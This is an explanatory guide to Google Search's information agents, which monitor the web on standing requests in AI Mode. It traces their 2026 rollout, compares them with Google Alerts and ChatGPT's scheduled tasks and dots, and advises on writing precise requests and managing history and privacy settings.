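# Google Search information agents: how they monitor the web for users, and how to use and judge them

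## What information agents are and how they reached users

An information agent is a Google Search feature that keeps watching for new information on a subject the user has named and sends the user a message when it finds some. The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* (2026) includes one of Google's examples, the request "keep me updated on nearby movie tickets for The Mandalorian and Grogu". The user only has to type this once. If a nearby cinema later puts seats on sale, the Google app should show a notification on the user's phone. The notification leads to a message called an update, which should name the cinema and the showings in a few sentences and link to pages with the details.

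The feature is in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a tab next to Images, Videos and Shopping where one of Google's Gemini models answers in prose instead of listing ranked results. The model breaks a question into many related searches and writes one response with links, and the user can ask follow-up questions in the same session. AI companies now use the word "agent" for a program that uses such a model to carry a task through several steps by itself, whereas a chatbot would give one reply and stop. Google calls the agents that people create and manage inside Search "search agents", and information agents are the first kind. Each one works from a standing request, an instruction that the user gives once and that stays in force, such as "alert me when this jacket is back in stock".

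Ordinary search answers a question only when somebody asks it, and so does AI Mode without an agent. A person waiting for cinema tickets may correctly learn on Monday that none are on sale yet, but by Thursday that answer is of little use. They have to remember to ask again, then compare the new answer with the old one to see whether anything has changed. An information agent is meant to do both for them.

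People who run a search themselves can see when the answer is poor and try different words. But if an agent handling a standing request misses an event, the user sees nothing, which looks the same as a week in which nothing happened.

### The announcement of 19 May 2026

Google announced information agents at I/O, its annual developer conference. *A new era for AI Search*, Google's post accompanying the event, describes agents that run in the background around the clock. They draw on the open web, "like blogs, news sites and social posts", and on Google's own fast-changing data, such as finance, shopping and sports data. The agent looks for changes relevant to the user's question and then sends what Google called an "intelligent, synthesized update, with the ability to take action". "Synthesized" here means that the agent summarizes what it finds, whereas a simpler service such as Google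 Alerts would forward a matching link.

The post gave two examples. In the first, a person looking for an apartment types out every requirement as it comes to mind, and the agent keeps scanning and notifies them when listings meet those requirements. In the second, a person wants to know as soon as a favourite athlete announces a sneaker collaboration, and the agent tells them when a new pair comes out.

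These requests are harder than they look. New apartment listings may appear every day, so an agent that cannot check six or seven conditions together will send its user many listings that meet only some of them. A sneaker announcement is rare and easy to recognise, but it loses most of its value within hours because the shoes sell out. The demonstration prompt in Li (2026), *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents*, refers only to "my favorite athletes", so the agent must either already know who they are or ask.

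Users can run several information agents at the same time, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). The Next Web listed other uses Google had in mind, including tracking flight prices, breaking news, the housing and job markets, weather and traffic. Its most detailed example was a stock-market agent that follows trading and financial news, summarises quarterly earnings reports and warns of large price swings.

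Google introduced several other Search changes the same day. AI Mode got a new default model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the search box was redesigned. Google also introduced follow-up questions directly from the AI summaries above ordinary results, wider booking and shopping functions, and custom-built visual layouts and small apps inside Search. It gave users in many more countries the option to connect Gmail and Google Photos.

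Search already had features that Google described as agentic. PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026) traces them to July 2025, when AI Mode began phoning local businesses in the United States to ask about prices and availability for users. That November, AI Mode's booking features for restaurants, events and local appointments expanded across the United States through partners such as OpenTable and Ticketmaster, and restaurant booking reached the United Kingdom in April 2026. These features carry out a task when the user asks, while information agents monitor the web and send alerts, which PPC Land places at a "different layer" from features that transact.

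Google did not say which actions it meant by "with the ability to take action", and both of its examples end with a notification. When the feature launched in June, Google described only "detailed updates and links to the web". The safest reading is that an update gives the user something to act on, such as a listing to open or a shop page to buy from, and that the user takes any action.

### Who got access, and when

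According to the May post, information agents would launch "this summer", first for subscribers to two paid plans, Google AI Pro and the more expensive Google AI Ultra. Bloomberg Government's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026) also reported that Google would at first limit some of the new features to paying subscribers.

Google's post did not limit the agents by country, but some press coverage did. The Next Web reported that they would go first to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, with other markets to follow at an unstated date. TechCentral.ie's *Google Search 2026 upgrade* (2026) described always-on agents as part of an "upcoming US update". The most likely explanation is that these outlets confused the agents with other features in Google's post. The post mentions the United States in connection with expanded booking functions, which were to reach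 everyone there over the summer, and custom mini apps, which were to start with American subscribers. Google may instead have had a narrower plan in May and dropped it.

On 12 June, a little over three weeks after the conference, Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced on X that information agents were available to Ultra subscribers "in all AI Mode languages & markets." In the post, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Rolls Out Information Agents In AI Mode For A Fee* (2026), Stein called these subscribers a "first group" and added, "We'll expand to more people this summer."

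A subscriber in Dublin or Delhi could therefore start at once by paying for Ultra, although press reports had suggested a wait. Pro subscribers in Chicago still had no access, even though Google had promised them a place in the first wave. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents* pointed out that day that the May plan had named Pro and Ultra together, and that Stein gave no date for Pro and did not mention whether people without a subscription would ever get the feature.

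Ultra cost $99.99 or $199.99 a month, according to Li, depending on the version. Google had just introduced the cheaper version at I/O for developers and other heavy users. It came with 20 terabytes of storage and five times Pro's usage limits in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents. It was also the cheapest plan that included information agents. PPC Land's *Google expands Search agents to all AI Mode languages for Ultra subscribers* (2026) observed that the restriction put the feature out of reach for the vast majority of AI Mode's billion-plus monthly users.

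It is less clear when Pro subscribers got access. Li reported in June that they would get it during the summer, but Google appears never to have announced the date. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) and *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) cover other additions to Search but not this one. These monthly summaries are selective, so the omission means little. Better evidence comes from Stein, who wrote on 28 September that "our Ultra and Pro subs have been using" the feature. Pro access therefore began between 12 June and 28 September. Google probably kept its promise of a summer launch for Pro, since "have been using" suggests more than a few days of use, but this inference rests only on Stein's wording.

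In the same post, Stein wrote that "now we're rolling it out to everyone globally", as quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All*. Schwartz adds that the feature would appear in the Google app over the following days, so some users might not see it yet. At launch the feature had required a subscription costing at least $99.99 a month, and three and a half months later it was free. Schwartz also writes that it was at first open to Ultra and Pro subscribers, but that was the plan in May and not what happened in June.

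Southern (2026) reported in *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally* that Search would now also suggest monitoring tasks to the wider public. Stein said the suggestions appear while people are searching. Someone searching for out-of-stock boots, for instance, might get an offer to watch for their return. Before this, users had to know the feature existed and ask for it explicitly.

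Stein also suggested more everyday uses than before, such as finding new restaurants and pop-ups nearby, holiday activities for children, price drops, and products back in stock. For shopping requests, the agent can use the Shopping Graph, Google's database of product listings, which Stein said contained more than 60 billion products.

### Three names for one feature

The feature goes by several names in help pages and news coverage. In May, Google used "Search agents" for the broad category and "information agents" for the first agents in it. Press coverage soon blurred the distinction. Li's June headline and PPC Land's headline both use "Search agents" for the rollout, although information agents were the only kind that had arrived.

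In September Stein wrote of "info monitoring capabilities in AI Mode", and the parts of the post that Schwartz quotes do not contain the word "agent". This is the same product as the information agents. Stein described it as something Ultra and Pro subscribers already had, the list of material it watches is close to the list from May, and Schwartz treats the September news as a wider release of what Google had announced at I/O. Stein gave no reason for the change of name in those passages. Perhaps "monitoring" seemed easier to explain to people who had never used an agent. "Agent" had also come to cover the Search functions that book tables and telephone shops, which this feature does not do.

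Here "information agent" stands for the feature throughout, whatever Google called it at the time.

### Usage, and access at the end of 2026

Google publishes many figures for products related to its information agents, but apparently none for the agents themselves. In May it said that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users and that queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, repeated the one billion figure on 22 July in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). He named agents among the new capabilities in Search but gave no user number for them. He did give user numbers for much smaller products, such as Antigravity, which 2.4 million people use each week. Only paying subscribers could have had an information agent at that date, so any figure would have been small compared with one billion.

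Alphabet's third-quarter results, on 28 October, did not fill the gap. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) does not mention information agents. It reports that Pichai credited the company's AI investments with driving growth in search queries, which were rising faster year on year than at any time in five years. In *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Kanchwala also reported Pichai as saying that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. That is consistent with people being willing to write the detailed requests an agent needs, but it is not evidence that they have set one up.

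Those results were unlikely to show much, because the quarter ended on 30 September, two days after the free rollout began. Total queries are also a poor measure of monitoring, since a person who hands a weekly search over to an agent stops typing it. AI Mode's billion monthly users are an upper limit on how many people could have an information agent, not an estimate of how many do.

Anyone who can use AI Mode can have an information agent without a subscription, under the terms of 28 September, which still appear to apply as of early December 2026. *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a Business Insider report on a document that Liz Reid, the head of Search, shared with some employees in October. The document sets out a plan to turn Search into a "personal knowledge agent". According to *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge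 agent’* (McNeal, 2026), Search would adapt to each user's needs and could eventually act for the user. The plan would also require people to share more personal information, and Google to obtain material that is now hard to get, such as textbooks and expert medical content. An information agent needs much less to begin work, since the user can put the whole request into a sentence.

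## Choosing between an information agent and other monitoring tools

Information agents have been free since late September, so price is no longer a reason to avoid them, but several older or narrower tools still do particular jobs better. Google runs at least four other services that monitor changes, OpenAI has two in ChatGPT, and many shops and public bodies send their own alerts. The tools overlap so much that a traveller waiting for a cheaper flight to Tokyo could use almost any of them.

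### Questions that decide the choice

A user can start by asking whether keywords can express the condition. For a product recall they usually can, because a page announcing it will almost always contain the maker's name, the model and the word "recall". An apartment hunter's requirements are harder to express in keywords, because one landlord writes "garden" and another "outdoor space", and no keyword means "under $2,000 a month". A language model can match such a request by its meaning, but the user can then only guess why one page produced an alert and another did not, whereas with keywords the user knows exactly what will trigger an alert.

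How quickly users need news depends on what they will do with it. Someone trying to buy limited-edition sneakers needs to know almost immediately, but news of a legal change that takes effect next year can wait until the weekend. A tool that reports the change within minutes only interrupts the user.

The number of possible sources matters too. If only one shop sells the product, or one ministry publishes the decision, that organisation's own alert is usually the best choice, because it has the information before a search engine can find it. A web search tool is more useful when the news could appear anywhere, as with a restaurant opening or a rumour about a sneaker collaboration.

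Using two tools makes sense when missing an event could have serious consequences. Someone who never hears about a pop-up restaurant misses a dinner, but a parent who never hears that a cot is unsafe could be putting a child at risk. If each tool misses one event in ten and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same event only once in a hundred times. Google Alerts and an information agent will probably fail together more often than that, because both depend on what Google has found on the web. Pairing either one with the cot manufacturer's mailing list would work better.

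### Google's other tools, and alerts from the sites themselves

Google Alerts, which dates from 2003, is a free service that emails users when new web results match their search terms. Users can get emails as matches appear, at most once a day or at most once a week. They can also take the results as a feed, a list of new items that a reader app collects automatically. The Next Web reports that Google describes information agents as the next evolution of Alerts. An agent can summarise a development, explain why it matters and compare competing views.

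Alerts is also poor at detecting changes to existing pages. When a sold-out jacket comes back in stock, little changes on the shop's page for it except a button or a line about stock. No new page appears, so a service that looks for new results may have nothing to send.

Scheduled actions, a feature of the Gemini app, rerun a user's prompt at a time the user sets. Google introduced them in 2025 for paying subscribers. They can run up to once a day, according to Li, while Gemini Spark, another Google agent, works at 15-minute intervals. Li suggests that the main advantage of information agents over both would be immediacy "on paper", and that qualification is justified. Google promises to find what users need "at exactly the right moment" and says that the agents run around the clock, but it appears to have published no checking interval. The agents could therefore run all day and still check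 any given page only occasionally.

Google added flight price tracking to AI Mode in August 2026. According to *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* (Sood, 2026), a traveller gives a destination, rough dates and any other requirements, and AI Mode shows current fares from more than 300 airlines and travel websites. If the fares are too high, the traveller can ask AI Mode to track them. Once the traveller confirms the alert, Google sends an email when the fare changes. The feature works in more than 180 countries and territories. Google Flights has had price alerts for years, but people can now set one up in conversation.

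Google has also suggested using information agents to track flight prices, so travellers can choose between an agent and the flight tracker. The flight tracker is safer for a chosen route and rough dates because it works from fares, asks for confirmation and serves one narrow purpose. However, Sood doesn't say how often it checks, and a short-lived fare could disappear before an email arrives. An information agent suits a looser request, such as news of any airline starting a direct route from the user's city.

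A site's own alerts cover the least but are often the best choice. A retailer may offer a "notify me" button on a sold-out product, and many parliaments, regulators and news sites have mailing lists or feeds. These alerts are normally free and come from the site's own records, so no outside program has to find and interpret the page. However, the user must know in advance which site will have the news and sign up to each one separately.

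### ChatGPT's scheduled tasks and dots

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an information agent is the monitoring task, one kind of scheduled task in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a task that checks for changes and sends a push notification or an email when it finds a relevant one. It can compare new results with information from earlier runs, and it can stop once a condition is met, such as the delivery of a parcel. The tasks can search connected apps as well as the web, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*.

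Unlike Google, OpenAI publishes limits on how often these tasks run. A free account can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day in a loose window such as "morning". Eligible paid plans allow hourly runs and exact times. Plus subscribers can have five active tasks and Pro subscribers 15. Every completed run can count against the subscriber's usage allowance, even when it finds nothing to report, and an hourly task runs 720 times in a 30-day month.

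A scheduled task can also stop without the user noticing. OpenAI warns that inactive tasks may pause automatically, and that a task pauses if it needs the user's approval or if the user archives or deletes its chat. It helps to check the Scheduled page now and then to confirm that a task is still active.

ChatGPT's Plus and higher plans also offer event-triggered tasks, which start when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, a site for sharing code. A Gmail task can respond to messages from one sender or with a certain subject. A user can therefore subscribe to a site's email alerts and have ChatGPT read each one as it arrives and pick out those that matter.

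OpenAI's dots are more ambitious "always-on agents" that keep working between conversations, each with its own cloud computer, according to the 29 September entry in *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). At first, a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had no access. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI also extended access to those European countries that day, according to its article *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

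*When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction* (Southern, 2026) observes that Google's monitoring and OpenAI's dots both continue after the user has made a request, but differ in their tasks, sources and controls. For example, an agent that watches the open web cannot detect that one family's internet bill has gone up by $10, because no public page will report it. If the family gives a dot access to the bill, it can detect the increase and look for a better deal.

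For other jobs, the two compete directly. One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that watches several websites for apartments matching a budget and preferences, which is almost exactly what Google proposed for information agents in May. Keverenge does not say how often dots check websites, so readers cannot tell from the published descriptions which would find an apartment sooner. A tab in the ChatGPT app shows what a dot is monitoring and lets the user remove tasks. Subscribers in the United States can also have a dot pay for things, but they must approve every purchase.

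A dot costs $20 a month, which is hard to justify for watching only public web pages, since an information agent is free. Keverenge makes a similar point about Meta Muse, a rival assistant that, where available, can watch eBay listings or flag missed emails for free. The subscription makes more sense for someone who already pays for ChatGPT or also needs private accounts watched.

### How a checking interval delays the news

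When a tool checks at fixed intervals and an event is equally likely to happen at any time, the average delay is half the interval. If the tool checks once every 24 hours, the delay is close to zero for an event just before a check and almost 24 hours for an event just after one. Every delay in between is equally likely, so the average is 12 hours. The average is 30 minutes for hourly checks and 7.5 minutes for checks every 15 minutes.

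Individual waits vary widely around the average. With daily checks, the user will hear about three in four events more than six hours after they happen. Someone who must always hear within an hour needs checks at least every hour, even though the average wait with hourly checks is 30 minutes.

Short-lived events are a more serious problem, because the tool may miss them. If a product is in stock for two hours, a daily check has a 2 in 24 chance of catching it, or about 8 percent. An hourly check will always catch it and will leave the buyer an average of 90 minutes to act. If the stock lasts only 30 minutes, an hourly check will catch it half the time.

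These figures assume that the timing of events is unrelated to the timing of checks, but the two are often related. If a shop always restocks at 9 a.m., a daily check at 8:55 will find the new stock almost a day late, while one at 9:05 will find it five minutes late. When events follow a timetable, choosing the right hour can therefore reduce the delay more than paying for more frequent checks. A search engine may also add to the delay by taking time to register that a page has changed.

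The table describes the tools as of early December 2026. The last column covers only the average wait for the next check or email.

| Tool | What it watches | How often it checks | How it reports | Cost | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information agent | Open web; Google's finance, shopping and sports data | Around the clock, with no published interval | Notification in the Google app, leading to a summary with links | Free | Unknown |
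| Google Alerts | New web results matching search terms | User chooses how often emails come | Email or feed with links | Free | 12 hours with daily emails |
| Scheduled actions | Whatever the prompt asks about | At most daily | Answer in the Gemini app | Paid plan at launch | 12 hours |
| Gemini Spark | Whatever the task asks about | Every 15 minutes | – | – | 7.5 minutes |
| Flight price tracking in AI Mode | Fares for a chosen trip | No interval given | Email when the fare changes | No separate charge mentioned | Unknown |
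| A site's own alert or feed | That site only | Site sends it from its own records | Usually email or feed | Usually free | Depends on the site |
| ChatGPT scheduled task, free account | Web and supported apps | At most daily | Push notification or email | Free, three active tasks | 12 hours |
| ChatGPT scheduled task, eligible paid plan | Web and connected apps | At most hourly | Push notification or email | Plus costs $20 a month, five active tasks | 30 minutes |
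| Dot | Web, connected apps and accounts | No interval given | In ChatGPT; by text for some US users | From $20 a month | Unknown |

A dash marks a detail that Li's comparison leaves out.

Information agents can't be ranked by speed because their waits are unknown. Based on what Google has published, an agent could report a restock within a minute or after half a day. A user who needs a guaranteed maximum interval between checks is better off with a tool that has a stated one, at least until a test has shown how the agent performs.

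### Three choices worked through

#### A rare restock

Suppose someone wants a keyboard that its maker produces in small batches. Four shops sell it, and each batch sells out in about two hours, so speed matters most. A free ChatGPT task or a Scheduled action, running once a day, would catch about one batch in 12. Google Alerts is also a poor fit because the shops will probably reuse their existing product pages.

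The buyer should first use the "notify me" button at each of the four shops, then add an information agent, which can draw on the Shopping Graph, to cover any other shop that gets the keyboard in stock. The request should give the exact model, the colour, the highest acceptable price and whether a used one will do. Otherwise the agent may report every second-hand keyboard of the same brand, and the buyer will stop opening the notifications.

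If the shops have no alerts, an hourly ChatGPT task is a reasonable second tool for someone who already pays for ChatGPT. Gemini Spark checks more often, which would cut the average delay by another 22.5 minutes. Neither helps a buyer who reads the message three hours later, so the alert should go to a phone with the sound on. This also applies to a dot, which can pay for the item but still needs the buyer's approval first.

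#### A weekly digest on a law

A landlord wants to follow a housing bill through parliament and read about it on Friday afternoons. The news isn't urgent, but it is spread across the parliament's website, newspapers and law firms' commentary, and the landlord wants a summary of it all.

A scheduled prompt suits this task better than an information agent. An agent reports when it finds something new, so a busy week in parliament could produce a message every day. Asking the agent for a daily summary may partly solve this. A Scheduled action in Gemini or a recurring task in ChatGPT can run every Friday with a prompt such as "list what has changed in this bill since last Friday, with a link to the official record for each change". A free ChatGPT account is enough, because the landlord needs only one run a week.

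An ordinary recurring task is better here than a monitoring task. It can send a message even in a week without news, so the landlord who reads "no changes this week" knows that it ran. A monitoring task would stay silent, and the landlord could not tell a quiet week from a paused task. Missing an update also does little harm, because the next week's digest can include it, particularly if the landlord's prompt requests the bill's current stage each time.

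The summary may contain mistakes. A weekly Google Alert for the bill's official name is free and gives the landlord a separate list of links to compare with the summary. The landlord should read the bill before acting on a change, for example by rewriting a tenancy agreement.

#### A safety recall

A parent wants to know if the maker of their baby's cot recalls it. This may never happen, but missing a recall could be dangerous. A recall is easy to describe in keywords, and the news will come from either the manufacturer or the safety regulator.

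The parent should therefore register the cot with the manufacturer and subscribe to the regulator's recall emails. In the United States, for example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission sends recall notices to anyone who signs up. An information agent can supplement these, because it can pick up news reports and parents' complaints before an official recall, and it still works if the manufacturer has an old address. But it should not be the only tool, because it would normally find nothing to report for years, and the parent could not tell whether it was still working.

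Most of the regulator's emails will concern heaters, bicycles and other products that the family does not own, and after a few months the parent may stop reading them. A Plus subscriber could have an event-triggered ChatGPT task compare each email with a list of products in the house. The original emails should stay in the inbox, since the task could misread one or pause. Every few months the parent can also look up the cot's model number on the regulator's website, which takes a minute and does not depend on any message arriving.

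## Setting up, changing and stopping an agent, and the data it uses

A user creates an information agent by sending one message in AI Mode. Google has explained the process mainly through announcements and demonstrations, so some on-screen labels may differ from the ones given here. Two weeks after the June launch, Google's help page for AI Mode did not cover information agents. In late August, Google's index of Search help articles listed guides to notebooks and grocery apps in AI Mode, but none to agents or monitoring.

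### Creating an agent

1. **Open AI Mode while signed in to a Google Account.** The Google app has an AI Mode button on its home screen. In a browser, the user types a question into the search bar and then chooses AI Mode. The app is the safer place to start, because the September rollout to all users went through it.
2. **Write the request, including "keep me updated on" or "alert me when".** Li reported in June that these phrases trigger an agent. In September, Stein only asked users to describe "exactly what to look for", so other wordings may work by now. A user can also accept an offer from Search to monitor something, but should check what it covers, since Search chose the wording.
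3. **Read the confirmation.** It should make clear that AI Mode will keep watching, and for what. An ordinary answer with links probably means that no agent exists yet, and the user should ask again with one of the two phrases.
4. **Allow notifications from the Google app.** On an Android phone, the switch is in Settings, under Notifications, App notifications and then Google, according to Google's *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search*. Google wrote those steps for a voice feature, but "All Google Notifications" should cover agents too. If it is off, an agent could find exactly what the user wanted without the phone showing anything.
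5. **Find the agent in AI Mode history.** On a computer, the history is on the left of the AI Mode page. The Next Web reported that users can still see every topic they are actively tracking.

Google or the press has described how to open AI Mode, which phrases to use and where the alerts arrive. Comparing the confirmation with the request and looking for the agent in the history straight away are only sensible precautions. They take a few seconds and rule out the simplest reason for getting no alerts from an agent, which is that the user never created one.

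### Changing and stopping an agent

To change an agent, the user opens its conversation in AI Mode history and writes a follow-up, such as "raise the limit to $2,400". The reply is worth reading as carefully as the first confirmation, in case AI Mode has replaced the whole request with the new sentence. The user can also turn the agent off from the same conversation.

Deleting the conversation also stops the updates, which could surprise people who clear their history now and then for privacy. AI Mode history has a "Delete all" command, which would presumably end every agent on the account.

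Automatic deletion may cause the same problem more slowly. Google deletes saved history after a period the user chooses, unless the user has chosen to keep it indefinitely. Google doesn't appear to have said whether this also stops an agent whose conversation is that old. If the period is 18 months, an agent watching for a cot recall might disappear in the nineteenth month without the parent noticing. Anyone who needs an agent for that long should check the deletion period and look in the history every few months to see that the agent is still there.

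### Writing a request precise enough to judge

Consider the request "Keep me updated on apartments in Chicago." If the agent reports a three-bedroom apartment at $4,000 a month, the user may be annoyed but can't call it a mistake, because the request allows it. An article about rising rents would fit the request too. A more useful version would be:

> Alert me when a new rental listing appears for a two-bedroom apartment in Lincoln Square or Ravenswood, Chicago. It must cost $2,200 a month or less, allow a cat and have a move-in date between March 1 and April 15, 2027. Leave out sublets, rooms in shared apartments and listings you have already sent me. Include property managers' own sites as well as the big rental sites. Send at most one message a day, and tell me if a listing does not mention one of my conditions. Stop after April 15, 2027.

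The subject is now a two-bedroom apartment to rent, which rules out apartments for sale. The trigger is a new listing, which rules out general news about the housing market and old listings whose rent has just fallen, say from $2,400 to $2,150. A user who also wants alerts about rent cuts can add "or when the rent on an existing listing drops to $2,200 or less".

Many events have more than one stage, and the request should name the stage that matters. Android Authority's *Google's AI Mode can now keep track of information for you* describes a demonstration in which the agent notifies the user when the basketball player A'ja Wilson announces a sneaker, and again when it goes on sale. A collector would want both notifications, but someone who only wants to buy a pair could ask for only the second.

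The rent limit is a number because the agent would have to guess what "affordable" means. The move-in dates are included because an apartment that is free next week is no use to someone whose lease ends in March.

The place is two named neighbourhoods. Google's suggestions include "near me", but that phrase is risky in a request that may run for months. In ordinary searches, Google interprets it from the user's current location or from places where the user has searched before. Google has apparently not said whether an agent keeps the location from the day of the request or updates it as the user moves. A Chicagoan who spends January in Phoenix could therefore get results for the wrong city.

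The exclusions remove results that technically fit the request but aren't what the user wants. A sublet is a rental listing, and a listing for a room in a two-bedroom apartment may well mention two bedrooms and a price under $2,200. Most users will add exclusions after the first few updates, because it is hard to think of them all in advance.

Naming sources is less certain to work. Search Engine Journal noted in June that Stein had not explained how agents choose sources for an update. The request therefore lists sites for the agent to include but doesn't limit it to them. An agent restricted to a rental site that Google can't read properly would find nothing. Naming the sites still helps the user know where to check for missed listings.

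Listings often leave out details such as whether cats are allowed. A strict agent would drop such a listing, and a lenient one would send it without comment. The instruction to point out missing conditions lets the user decide whether to phone the landlord.

The limit of one message a day prevents a run of separate messages when several suitable apartments appear on the same afternoon. In a market where apartments go within hours, it is better to remove the limit. GBH (2026) reported in May that Search would be able to carry out tasks over time, including searches at regular intervals and a weekly scan of the internet. This suggests Google had scheduled tasks in mind for Search, but it isn't evidence that an information agent will follow a schedule.

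The end date is there because the listings are useless once the user has moved. The user should also put the date in a calendar and turn the agent off by hand.

The table compares each request with what Google has shown or said. Where the last column has no example, the instruction is reasonable to try but not to rely on until the agent has followed it a few times.

| Part of the request | Wording used | Support from Google's examples and statements |
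|---|---|---|
| Subject | Two-bedroom apartment to rent | Every example names a subject |
| Triggering condition | A new listing appears | Examples include new listings, product releases and price drops |
| Requirements | Rent, cat, move-in date | In the May apartment example, the user lists all their requirements |
| Place | Two named neighbourhoods | Examples use "nearby" and "near me" |
| Exclusions | Sublets, shared apartments, repeats | No example |
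| Sources | Property managers' sites and rental sites | Google names only the general kinds of source |
| Timing | At most one message a day | A weekly scan for Search tasks in general |
| End date | April 15, 2027 | No example |

Before leaving the agent to run, the user can ask AI Mode an ordinary question with the same conditions. If it finds four suitable apartments now, new ones will probably appear within weeks. If it finds none, the conditions may be too narrow, and the agent could easily send nothing for a month.

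### What a long-lived request can reveal

Someone who searches once for a drug could be a student or a worried friend, but someone who keeps a request for news of every new trial of that drug running for eight months is more likely to be a patient or a close relative. A request for vacancies at three competing firms suggests that the user wants to leave their job. Even the apartment request reveals a budget, a moving date, two preferred neighbourhoods and a pet.

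Users can often leave the most revealing part out of a request without making the agent less useful. An agent asked to "alert me when the regulator approves a new migraine drug" will find the same news whether or not the user adds "because my current one has stopped working". A job seeker is safer using a personal account and hiding notification previews on the phone's lock screen, where a colleague might read them. These are ordinary precautions that Google's instructions for AI Mode do not call for.

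Users can ask a single sensitive question more privately in a temporary thread in AI Mode. Google introduced these threads on 17 November 2026, according to HelenTech's *Google 検索の AI モード、履歴に残さず質問できる「一時的なスレッド」を展開。パーソナライズにも影響しない* (2026). Google does not save them in the account's search history or use them for personalisation, and the conversation disappears when the user closes it. They are therefore poorly suited to agents, which need a conversation that lasts.

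### Search history and personalised recommendations

Two settings control most of what Google saves and reuses. The first, Search Services History, determines whether Google saves a signed-in user's activity in Search, Maps, Shopping and several related services. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists search queries, AI Mode's responses, uploaded images, clicked ads and data from connected apps among the saved items. A standing request to an agent would presumably count as a query, and the agent's replies as responses. On a shared device, the history may also include someone else's activity.

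Google has been gradually replacing an older setting, Web & App Activity, with this one, so some people may still have the older one. Google can also use the history to choose ads if personalised ads are on. For example, a person who monitors cheap flights to Lisbon may start seeing ads for hotels there.

AI Mode still works with history off, but users can't return to earlier conversations, and Google warns that features relying on past activity may be unavailable. Users manage their agents through AI Mode history, so they probably need to keep history on, though Google does not appear to have confirmed this.

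The second setting, Personalized Recommendations, decides whether Search tailors results and AI responses to the user. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists age, gender, home and work addresses, saved items and activity on other Google sites among the information Google can use. This information is one way for AI Mode to guess which athletes someone means by "my favorite athletes". With the setting off, Search still uses the current location, recent searches and saved addresses.

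An agent needs little of this when the request is precise. The apartment request already contains everything the agent has to know, so the user could turn off personalised recommendations and probably lose nothing. The updates might even be easier to judge, because the user would not have to wonder whether an odd one came from the request or from an old search.

### Connecting Gmail, Photos and other apps

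Personal Intelligence is Google's name for AI Mode's use of a person's own data. In its basic form, it uses earlier searches and activity in Search and Maps. Users can also connect other Google apps. If someone asks for restaurant ideas for a trip, AI Mode can then find the hotel booking in Gmail and look at where the person has eaten before.

The connections began as a feature for paying subscribers in the United States. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced a wider US release in March, and many more countries followed in May. On 23 November, Stein's *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (2026) announced the addition of Google Wallet, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) says that AI Mode can read information from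 accounts in Wallet but cannot move money.

An information agent doesn't need any of these apps to watch public web pages. Connecting Gmail might help with a loose request, such as news about "the bands I've bought tickets for", because the receipts are there. But Google describes Personal Intelligence in terms of AI Mode's answers, so it is unclear whether an agent consults the connected apps each time it checks. Typing the bands' names is more dependable and reveals less.

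Users may still feel some pressure to connect apps. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*, reported that Google was showing pop-ups in AI Mode urging people to link more apps. He thought the approach "a bit extreme" and noted that Personal Intelligence also works without them.

When a user connects an app to AI Mode, all Search services get access to it, including Maps, Shopping and Translate, according to Google's help page on connecting apps. The user can disconnect the app under Connected Apps in the Search Personalization settings of their Google Account. Soon, a "Personalization" icon below each tailored response should also show what context AI Mode used. If the icon appears on agents' updates too, users will be able to see quickly why an agent keeps making unsuitable suggestions, for example because it is using an outdated food preference.

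### Training and human review

Google uses saved Search history to improve its services, including by training AI models. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, may read queries and AI responses. They look for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones. Before Google uses the data for training or outside reviewers see it, Google disconnects it from the user's account, and it uses filters designed to remove identifying and sensitive details.

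Disconnecting an account does not always make a request anonymous. A request for "head pharmacist jobs within five miles" of a named village could still point a reviewer to one person, while thousands of people in Chicago might have written the apartment request. The filters may catch identifying details, but it is safer to leave them out.

Google doesn't train its models directly on a whole Gmail inbox or Photos library, but it does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that AI Mode draws from them to answer a prompt. Reviewers see some of this material. If an email is short or especially relevant, the summary may be the whole email. Google advises people not to connect apps that contain confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Chen (2026), in *AI Mode Personal Intelligence*, writes that Google can also use data from connected content apps for advertising.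 The article is labelled AI-assisted, so this claim is best checked against Google's current help page.

A separate setting controls whether Google saves images and other media. In a notice that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, Google told users that this setting would be on automatically if their Web & App Activity was on. A user who wants to upload a photo of a prescription to explain a request should turn the setting off first, or type the drug's name instead. Google promises to ask permission before it shares saved media with outside reviewers to improve its models.

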